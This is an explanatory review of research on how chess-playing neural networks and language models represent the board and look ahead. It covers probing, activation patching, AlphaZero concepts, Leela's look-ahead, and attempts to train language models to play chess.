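A is a list of 512 activations. W is a table of 512 × 13 weights, with one column for each thing that can be on the square: six kinds of piece for the player to move, six for the opponent, and one for an empty square. Multiplying A by W gives 13 scores. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all 13 exponentials. If "my knight" scores 4, "empty" scores 1 and the other eleven options score 0, the probabilities are 80% for the knight and 4% for an empty square.

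This kind of probe is called linear because it only multiplies and adds the activations. It can't replay a game, so if it names the pieces correctly, the network must already have computed most of the position. But some squares are easy to guess, since at least half the board is always empty. As a control, Karvonen trained the same probes on networks with random parameters, and they still got about 75% of the squares right, so probes on a trained network should be judged by how far they exceed that figure.

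A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. To test use, a researcher can intervene by changing the activations:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the list of activations, p is a direction taken from the probe, and α sets the size of the change. If subtracting the direction for "my pawn on c2" makes the model play as though the pawn were gone, later layers depend on that information.

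Intervention experiments also need controls. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines how the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues represents pieces pinned to the king. A probe detected pins much better in this network than in an untrained one, and pushing the activations along the pin direction changed the predicted chance of winning. But an equal push along the direction for a broader fact, that a king is in line with an enemy bishop, rook or queen, changed it more. Both results are weak evidence about how the network plays, because the move it recommended rarely changed.

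### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in a network that had learned only from self-play. They used the components of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as mobility and king safety, and wrote 116 further concepts, including forks and pins. For a concept with a numerical value c, they trained a probe to minimise

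average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

where z is the 16,384 activations of one layer. The first term measures the error. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero and makes the probe rely on a small part of the layer. The researchers repeated this for all 20 layers and for versions of the network saved throughout training.

Each probe's accuracy is given as r², which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. By layer 10 of a well-trained network, r² for Stockfish 8's overall score exceeded 0.75. Many concepts were easier to predict from the inner layers than from the network's input, so the network had computed something closely related to them.

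Many of the concepts became readable around 32,000 steps into a million-step training run. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from the concepts. Early in training, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

Probe accuracy also peaked at different depths for different concepts. It rose throughout the network for mate threats, but for threats in general it peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply, so later layers had either discarded the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A probe of the last layer alone can therefore miss information that the network used earlier.

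Some of the probes' largest errors reflected a difference between the engines. In 12 extreme cases, the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was much too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't have to account for this, because its search plays out captures first, but AlphaZero's network often has to evaluate positions halfway through an exchange.

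McGrath and colleagues note that their method measures correlation, not causation. A probe for king safety might be detecting something that usually accompanies a safe king, and they did not edit the activations to test this.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The concepts in that study all came from people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ones that people might not know. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to others, and found directions v that separated the preferred line from the rejected ones:

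minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

At each step, z⁺ is the network's activations in the preferred line and z⁻ is its activations in a rejected one. A direction that meets this condition represents something that increases along the lines AlphaZero prefers, as piece activity might. The researchers reversed the inequality to find what AlphaZero avoids.

Many such directions are useless because they apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach each direction to an earlier version of AlphaZero, training that version on example positions and testing it on new ones. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder, keeping the directions that they could rebuild more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

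Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried more positions. All four improved. In one position, most players would continue an attack by capturing on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board.

The players' scores measured how often they found AlphaZero's move. Players could have improved by learning a particular concept or by getting a better general sense of the moves AlphaZero tends to play. Results from four players can't separate these explanations. The study does show that some of the patterns in the network are simple enough for an expert to learn from examples.

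### Forks and pins in Maia-3

Chessformer networks are easier to examine than AlphaZero's because each token represents one square of the board. Monroe and colleagues studied Maia-3, the Chessformer that predicts human moves. They trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of Maia-3's calculation using features that are easier to interpret. Many of the transcoder's 8,192 features responded to recognisable patterns such as forks and pins, and were most active on the squares involved. They published the first 20 features from each layer to avoid choosing only the clearest examples.

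They describe this work as preliminary. It also concerns a model of human play, so it doesn't show that Leela's network has the same features.

The same study compared the two parts of Chessformer's attention, the biases and the ordinary attention scores. The biases for a given square had an average correlation of 0.77 between positions, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary scores. The biases therefore mostly describe the fixed geometry of the board, though they also adapt to the position. In one attention head of the Leela version, for example, they covered many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves late in the game.

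*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) provides some evidence about what individual parts of a network do. Litman disabled parts of the smallest Maia-3, which has 5 million parameters, and found one attention head that suppresses aimless knight moves.

### From Othello-GPT to chess

Researchers first looked for an internal board in models trained on records of Othello games. In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip their opponent's. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. They could read the state of the board from the model's activations, and when they edited the activations to represent a different board, the model chose moves that were legal on that board.

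Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe to read the board from the model. Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe works if its labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". The model stores each disc relative to the player to move, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe that labels discs by color can't account for that change.

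These experiments worked well only for a model trained on millions of randomly generated games. A model trained on games between people gave poor results, possibly because real games don't teach a model to track the board. Karvonen suspected that 132,921 human games were too few, and tested this with 16 million chess games from Lichess.

Karvonen trained two models from random parameters, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, the other with 16 layers and 50 million. Both were trained only to predict the next character of PGN text, using a vocabulary of 32 characters. The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which Karvonen rates at about 1300, and the smaller one scored 46%. Memorised games can't explain this, because in a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

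Karvonen then trained linear probes on 10,000 new games and tested them on another 10,000:

| Model | Squares read correctly | Player's skill read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, random parameters | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, random parameters | 75.0% | 70.2% |

An accuracy of 99.6% per square means about one wrong square in every four boards. If the errors were independent, the probes would read the whole board correctly 77% of the time.

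The skill probe classified White as rated either below 1550 or above 2050. The text contained no ratings, but a player's strength helps to predict the next move, so the model had learned to estimate it. Probes were most accurate for the board at layer 6 of the smaller model and layer 12 of the larger one, and for skill at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the models first compute the board and some possible moves, and that the skill estimate then influences which move they choose.

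### Deleting a piece and adding skill

To test whether the models use the board, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted its direction from the activations. The text of the game stayed the same. If the model relied on its internal board, its moves should now be legal on a board without that piece. Karvonen tried this in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each:

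| Model | Moves legal on the real board | Moves legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The unedited models usually made illegal moves on the altered board because they moved the missing piece. After the edit, more than 90% of their moves were legal on that board, even though no text had described the position to them. This is strong evidence that the models use an internal board to choose moves. But the edits were imprecise and made the positions of some other pieces less distinct. When Karvonen searched for the best edit size in each position, the share of legal moves rose to about 98%.

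Karvonen also changed the models' estimate of skill. Subtracting the average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from those in 2,000 games by strong players gave a skill direction. The models then played Stockfish's lowest level with this direction added or subtracted. These are their scores over 5,000 games:

| Model and starting position | Unedited | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
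| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding skill helped most after random moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of games with random moves as played by weak players, so the models were probably predicting weak moves for that reason. This supports one of Carlini's two explanations for why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had trouble with puzzles after absurd moves, which is that such moves imply weak players. In Karvonen's models, this effect accounts for a large part of the strength lost after random moves.

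### How a transformer can compute the board

An ordinary program keeps a board in memory and updates it after each move. A contributor to the discussion of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* explains why a transformer can't easily do this. Attention in one layer can use only what the layers before it computed for earlier tokens. If the board after move 20 is complete only at layer 12, layer 6 can't use it to compute the board after move 21, so the model has to work out much of the board again from the moves.

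A model could work out what is on a square such as f3 by finding the latest move that ended there. "Nf3" would mean a knight, unless the knight has since moved away or been captured. A later "Nd4" doesn't show which knight moved, so the model needs information about other squares to decide.

*Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposes an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN text computes the board position. Earlier work had shown that such models represent the board internally but had not explained how they compute that representation.

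### Legal moves from an incoherent model

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, based on Connect 4, where players drop discs into seven columns. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full. A model that always gives every column the same probability would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

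The researchers therefore proposed two stricter tests. The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same position, such as 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 and 1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Nf3. A model that tracks the position should accept the same continuations after both, where accepting a continuation means giving every token in it a probability above 1%. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the model recognises continuations that are legal after only one of them.

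They first tried this on transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. The best model almost always chose a valid turn, and a probe could identify its current intersection 99% of the time. But it passed the compression test in only half the cases, and a map reconstructed from its routes included streets that ran in impossible directions.

They then tested two versions of Othello-GPT. They also made some games take a detour by replacing the model's move with a random legal one, and counted how many games the model completed without an illegal move:

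| Training games | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Legal games, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0% | 27% | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Random games | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The usual tests had shown little difference between the model trained on random games and the one trained on championship games, but Vafa and colleagues conclude that only the first had recovered the rules.

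The compression test's 1% threshold treats unlikely moves as if they were illegal. A model of human play could track the board perfectly and still fail the test because it gave a rare move 1.1% after one move order and 0.9% after another. The detour test doesn't have this problem, and the championship model failed it too. But that model had also learned from far fewer games, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of game from that of the amount of data. Karvonen's results, published three months earlier, show that a model can learn a usable representation of the board from human games if it has enough of them.

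### Forcing chess models into errors

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, ran a similar test on chess models without a probability threshold. They trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods. A program played White against each model, choosing the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

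None of the models followed the rules in every game. One of the most reliable had learned next-token prediction from 16 million Lichess games, and 99.85% of its moves in ordinary test games were legal. This table shows how often it broke the rules at some point in a game, including by ending the record too early:

| How White chose its moves | After openings from the training games | After 60 random half-moves |
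|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| To provoke an illegal reply | about 39% | 86.4% |
| To mislead a board probe | about 6% | 24.5% |

The model's high rate of legal moves thus depended partly on staying in familiar positions. Training on random games had solved this problem in Othello, but it did not in chess. An equivalent model trained on 10 million random chess games broke the rules in 97% of games against the program that provoked illegal replies, although just over half of those failures were premature endings.

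The models' most common errors included choosing a piece that couldn't move and making illegal moves such as jumping over another piece. Some of these errors could come from an incorrect representation of the board or from a failure to apply the rules to a correct one. Toshniwal and colleagues had also found that their model located pieces more reliably than it predicted how they could move.

The last row of the table seems to contradict Karvonen. If the model used the board that the probe reads, misleading the probe should have caused more illegal moves than playing at random, but it caused fewer. Balogh and Jelasity also trained a version of the model to make its board easier to read. The probe's accuracy rose from 97.0% to almost exactly 100%, but the share of legal moves did not improve (99.83%, compared with 99.85% for the original). They conclude that in most of their models, the board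 that the probe reads plays no causal role in predicting the next token.

The disagreement may largely come from which layers the researchers examined. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, while Karvonen edited the middle ones. When Karvonen edited only the fifth layer of the smaller model, 85.5% of its moves fitted the altered board. Editing only the eighth and last layer gave 42.5%, hardly more than the 41.0% without any edit. By the last layer, the model has probably finished using the board to select a move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* likewise found that Othello-GPT uses its board only in certain layers and at certain points in the game. Editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's models would test this explanation directly.

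Together, the experiments suggest that game-record models use an internal board, but their knowledge of the rules is uneven. Some of Balogh and Jelasity's models also became suddenly unreliable once a game passed 150 half-moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. A general procedure for updating a board would not depend on game length in this way.

### What is known about general language models

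For general language models, the evidence is mostly behavioural. Outside researchers can't probe GPT, Gemini or Claude because the companies don't give access to the models' activations. Researchers can probe models with downloadable weights, but the main chess tests ask a model for the position and check its answer.

*Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games for tracking positions, describes two ways of scoring such answers. One requires the whole board to be exactly right. The other compares the legal moves on the model's board with those on the real one, so a misplaced queen usually lowers the score more than a misplaced pawn. Neither method can show whether the model had the correct board in its activations but made a mistake writing it down.

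Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, come closer to testing what such models represent internally. They trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, and they learned very similar features. This shows that ordinary language models can learn to represent a board when they are trained on a game, but not that they learn to represent a chessboard from general text.

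Vafa and colleagues tested general models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer. The researchers then gave it two sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible, and asked whether further statements were consistent with them. GPT-4 treated the two sets alike in only 21% of cases. Llama 3 70B solved 98% of the puzzles and treated the two sets alike in 25% of cases. These models are now old, and the test did not involve chess, but the results show why correct answers alone are weak evidence of a coherent internal model.

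Reasoning models can also write the position down as they work. The text can then hold some of the board information that a game-record model has to keep in its activations, and a probe of the activations could miss it. A researcher could test whether the model uses this written board by moving a piece in the text and checking whether the model's choice of move changes to match.

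## Do the networks look ahead?

At least one of Leela's networks can look ahead without any search. On hard tactical puzzles, it works out a later move in the same pass that chooses the first one, and its choice of first move partly depends on the later one. But its last layers sometimes override a winning move that earlier layers had found. Reasoning models write out lines of play before they answer. In the one game where researchers have measured this closely, the models' choices depended mostly on the first step of each line.

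Look-ahead can take different forms in an example from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. An engine finds this sequence by search, using code that makes each move on an internal board. A network playing without search never receives the later positions, so it would have to work out the rook move in its activations while choosing the knight move. A reasoning model can write down the three moves, which then become part of its input.

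### A future move inside one pass

Jenner and colleagues studied the policy output of T82, a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They first retrained it slightly, without weakening its play, to use only the current board, so that they could alter a position without inventing a history for it.

To find positions that are hard to judge at a glance, they filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles using a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less and T82 gave each at least 50%. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

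Their main method was activation patching. They ran T82 on a puzzle and on an altered version with one piece added, removed or moved. They chose alterations that made T82 stop rating the solution as a good move but hardly affected the weak network's choice. Then they copied the activations for a single square, at a single layer, from the altered run into the original one. If T82 then gave the solution a lower probability, the original activations for that square had held information T82 needed.

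In the example, the altered square (h6) mattered most in the early layers and the knight's destination (g6) in the late ones. In the layers between, the most important square was h4, where the rook would land on White's next turn. The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. Patching the destination of the follow-up move in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the 61 remaining squares lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would cut 50% to 37%.

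One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information back to the first move. It often has a large attention weight linking the two destinations, g6 and h4 in the example. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks among the network's 360 heads. They blocked the heads for the piece making the follow-up move from passing information out of the square that piece would move to, so the network could not use what the piece would attack from there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions.

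They also trained a probe to predict the follow-up move. It compares the activations at the first move's destination, h₁, with those at every square y:

P(y) = softmax( (U·h_y) · (V·h₁) + c )

U and V are learned tables of weights, and c is a learned constant. A second probe of the same kind finds the square the piece moves from. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

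### What the choice of puzzles leaves open

The selected puzzles are 2.5% of the original set, so the experiment doesn't show how often T82 looks ahead in ordinary positions. The filters also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply went to the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. In the other 17%, the effects were generally weaker, and the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

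The 92% accuracy also applies only to positions with one clear line to predict. Jenner and colleagues would call what T82 does search only if it compared different lines, which they did not test.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested this on 609 puzzles where T82 split its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Disrupting the square of a follow-up move in one line often made T82 more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if it compares lines.

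Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven half-moves ahead, though the probe's accuracy at that distance was low. The effects depended heavily on which moves shared a destination square. When the opponent's replies went to squares that no other move shared, those squares had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. In an engine's search, by contrast, the opponent's best reply determines a move's value. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

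### Winning moves that the last layers override

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that T82 solved, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at puzzles it failed. To get a choice of move after every layer, they switched off the later layers' contributions and sent the intermediate activations through the normal policy output. The resulting policies, played as separate agents, were rated 1082 after the eleventh layer, 1670 after the fourteenth and 2268 after the last. The final layer therefore improves play considerably overall.

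In some puzzles, however, an earlier layer ranked the solution first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles. With filters otherwise similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that T82 solved.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for most of the forgotten puzzles, although a series of intermediate policies has many chances to hit on the right move, especially since early layers tend to prefer captures. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the solution was still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so only the final feed-forward step displaced it. The tests for look-ahead also gave much the same results as on solved puzzles. Probes predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

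The moves that T82 dropped were mostly aggressive. The solutions included a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and T82 replaced the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3%. Yet its value output rated the position after the solution higher in 97.0% of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues compared the layers' preferences using Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation terms and found that late layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

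They then shifted the activations in the next-to-last layer to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. With this change, T82 solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before and failed 129 it had previously solved. This is good evidence that a preference for safety causes many of the failures. But T82 also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the change did more than recover answers the network had already found. A more aggressive policy helps with puzzles in general, and training a Leela network on puzzles alone made it much weaker in full games.

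Training on the forgotten puzzles would not have encouraged this caution. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces T82's training targets, the solution received 93.1% of the visits on average. Such positions are probably too rare in self-play for the network to learn when its usual caution is wrong. The full engine can still find the winning move, but it needs more search to do so.

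These results strengthen the case that T82 looks ahead, because signs of look-ahead appear even when it plays the wrong move. They also mean that finding look-ahead inside a network is not enough to predict its move.

### A stronger Leela network

The evidence for BT4, Leela's stronger network, is thinner. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin and colleagues split BT4's calculations into simpler features and changed these to see which ones affected a move.

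In the researchers' main example, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The mate depends on a bishop on d3 that protects h7, and BT4's activations contained this information. Strongly suppressing the features that carry it cut the move's probability to 0.7%. When the researchers instead added a feature indicating that Black's rook defended h7, the probability fell to 9.3%.

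The obstacle was White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn from the board raised the probability of checkmate to 91.7%, and deleting only the network's feature for the pawn raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 gave defence too much weight. This resembles the caution in T82, but it is a single position, and a mate in one requires no follow-up move. Lin and colleagues also report that another example reproduces the look-ahead Jenner and colleagues found, with a more complete chain of steps, but one example can't show how often BT4 looks ahead.

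They also compared BT4's top two moves across many positions. The two moves shared only about 13 of the 100 features that most influenced each one, and about 3 when BT4 was confident. BT4 therefore seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel. This doesn't show that it looks ahead from each move, because a feature can describe an attack or a defence on the current board.

### A model that writes its own search tree

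In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a model to look ahead explicitly, as T82 may do internally. The model has 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as Gemini, but it learned only from text about board games, including 3.1 billion chess positions, and can't hold a conversation.

The model's input contains a position, a move and a series of commands. The model writes the position after the move, with one token per square, then lists legal moves with a predicted chance of winning for each, and names the best one. It can therefore supply the rules as well as the evaluations.

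In what the researchers call external search, outside code runs MCTS and asks the model for each new position, its legal moves and their values. The code keeps track of the tree but uses no chess program. If an answer is unreadable, the code abandons that branch. Playing strength rose with the number of simulations:

| Simulations per move | Elo | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | |
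| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

Using 2,000 simulations added 286 points. The ratings are tied to Stockfish's blitz ratings on CCRL, although the model is far too slow to play blitz. The 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues received a rating of 2926 in the same tournament, compared with 2299 in their own, so only the differences between rows are informative.

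To teach the model internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained it further on search trees written out as text, with values from Stockfish. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each step and how far ahead to look. The model evaluates the moves in the current position, writes out the position after each of the most promising ones, evaluates the replies, and uses the results to update its evaluation of the first moves. In one published example, it first chose a move to d6. After looking one step further along three lines, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

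The model played better when it considered more moves and looked further ahead, in tests of up to four moves at each step and two further half-moves. It wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. This figure measures how well it followed the procedure, not whether its evaluations were right.

The model also tracked positions reliably. Given a position and a move, it wrote the next position correctly 100.0% of the time in Lichess puzzles and 99.6% of the time on randomly generated boards. If errors are independent, 99.6% accuracy per move means it would have the right board after ten half-moves 96% of the time. A transformer can therefore learn to search in text when its training data includes examples of how to do it.

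### What reasoning models write before a move

General reasoning models write ordinary prose instead of a fixed tree. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reproduces an example in which o3 plays Black, with its king on d8 and queen on h1. o3 first decodes the FEN line and lays out the board. It then considers capturing a rook on c1, and later goes back to check how the pieces can move.

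Developers of proprietary models usually release only summaries of this reasoning, which makes its depth hard to measure. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore studied 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. They used four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board instead of chess, because models may have memorised a lot of chess. They then used another model, GPT-5, to convert 9,696 pieces of reasoning into trees of the moves mentioned.

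The deepest line in a tree averaged only 1.78 half-moves, and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research estimated that human players of the same game look four to six half-moves ahead, though it inferred this from their choices and not from anything they wrote. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking deeper made no measurable difference.

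No one has published an equally detailed measurement for chess, but indirect evidence suggests that some models write few future moves there too. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) checks the moves and pieces named in chess reasoning against the current board. This method would count a sensible future move as an error, but the researchers found few such cases when they reviewed the results.

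Errors in the imagined positions also become more common as lines get longer. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) found that models with downloadable weights often put pieces on the wrong squares in chess commentary. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly avoided this, but without access to chess tools their lines became inconsistent after several moves. Wen and colleagues found cases where GPT-5 reasoned soundly about a position but still gave an inferior move, for example by overlooking that a pawn should promote to something other than a queen.

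### Does the written analysis decide the move?

Chen and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of the reasoning and having the model choose again. They did this with three models:

| Deleted from the reasoning | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0% and 0.4% |
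| The final decision and the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5% |

The text influences the move, since deleting the analysis of the chosen move often changed the choice. But nearly all the effect came from paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences, and deleting the deeper lines made little difference. In a separate analysis, a formula that scored only the position after each first move predicted every tested model's choices better than one that used the whole tree.

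The deletion test may understate the role of deeper analysis. It removes lines but leaves nearby paragraphs that describe a move as strong, and those paragraphs may already contain the conclusion of the deleted lines. The results also may not apply to chess or to the strongest proprietary models.

The explanation a model gives with its move is even weaker evidence that it looked ahead. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), which maps research on chess, treats calculating lines, choosing a move and explaining it as separate abilities. In two examples from *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a chess model gave nearly identical explanations for very different boards and said that both were checkmate. Neither was, because Black could block the check with a knight on the first board and was not in check on the second.

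Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested how much such explanations contain. GPT-4.1 mini chose and explained moves in endgame puzzles, and two other models tried to work out which move it had chosen. These are their success rates on 50 puzzles, each with three styles of explanation:

| What the second model received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
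| The position | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| The position and the explanation, with mentions of the move hidden | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| The position and the full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The explanations hardly helped when the name of the move was hidden. But the two readers were weak at the task, giving a readable move in fewer than half of those trials, so a better chess player might have learned more from the same text.

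Even an irrelevant explanation can change how a model ranks moves. When Parfenova gave Qwen2.5 32B short explanations taken from other puzzles, the model ranked the correct move among its top three legal moves in 26% of puzzles, down from 42% when it received only the position.

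## Can a language model be trained or connected to play like an engine?

Connecting a language model to an engine's network has worked much better than training it further on chess text. Queen, which joins a small language model to a Leela network, plays about as well as the median grandmaster on Lichess, at least against engines. Models of similar size without such a network have improved mainly at puzzles. A language model can also call an engine as a tool and match the engine's play by passing on its moves, but the results are then little evidence of how well the model itself plays.

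### Rewarding good moves

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each model wrote eight answers per position, and each answer earned a reward r. Training made an answer more likely if its reward was above the average of its group:

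advantage = (r − average of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

One version gave a reward of 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. With this reward, the model has nothing to learn from when all eight answers are wrong. The other version set the reward to the move's chance of winning, as predicted by the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues. A move rated at 67% then gets a higher reward than one rated at 30%, even if neither is the solution.

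The graded reward usually worked better, and the all-or-nothing reward failed completely with two of the three models. But every model's score levelled off at 25% to 30% of the test puzzles, while the network that supplied the rewards solves 95.4%. Training the models beforehand on about 1,000 samples of o3's reasoning made their analysis more thorough but did not raise this limit.

The prompts listed the legal moves, and without the list the models learned nothing useful. The list also showed which moves gave check or checkmate, because it used SAN, which marks checks with a plus sign and checkmates with a hash sign. In one example, the model chose "Qg7#" from the list after calling this checkmate "direct but risky". The models did much worse with UCI notation, which has no such marks. Hwang and colleagues suggest this is because SAN is more common in the models' original training text,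 but the marks may also have helped.

The researchers conclude that the models had too little chess knowledge for training with rewards to build on. Before the chess training, none of them could write the correct FEN line after one to five given moves. The best model chose the better of two moves 53.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. This explanation is plausible, but the training was also short, consisting of a single pass through the positions.

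More chess data seems to help. Hwang and colleagues cite ChessLLM, a language model that reached a rating of 1788 after further training on 20 billion tokens of complete games, but they warn that such training can damage a model's ordinary writing. *ChessArena* trained Qwen3-8B on conversations about chess and on reasoning from its own contest, then rewarded it using Stockfish's evaluations. The model rose from near the bottom of the contest's ranking to first among non-reasoning models given a list of legal moves, but it still could not beat Maia-1100.

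### Learning from written explanations

Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, turned an engine's puzzle solutions into written reasoning. Stockfish found the best line in each puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash received that line and wrote a short analysis as if it had found the line itself. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 39,000 of these analyses, then used reinforcement learning on about as many new puzzles. The resulting model, C1, receives a FEN line and lists of the pieces and legal moves.

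| Model | Beginner puzzles | Expert puzzles | All 900 puzzles | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 after learning from analyses | 51% | 26% | 40.9% | 188 |
| C1 after reinforcement learning | 65% | 22% | 48.1% | 178 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65% | 19% | 40.8% | 6,418 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 31% | 76.7% | 12,193 |

The original Qwen3 model solved almost none of the puzzles. These scores count only the first move, so they aren't comparable with those of Hwang and colleagues, who required the whole solution. C1 outscored the model that generated its training text, but C1's chess knowledge came from Stockfish, which had supplied the answers.

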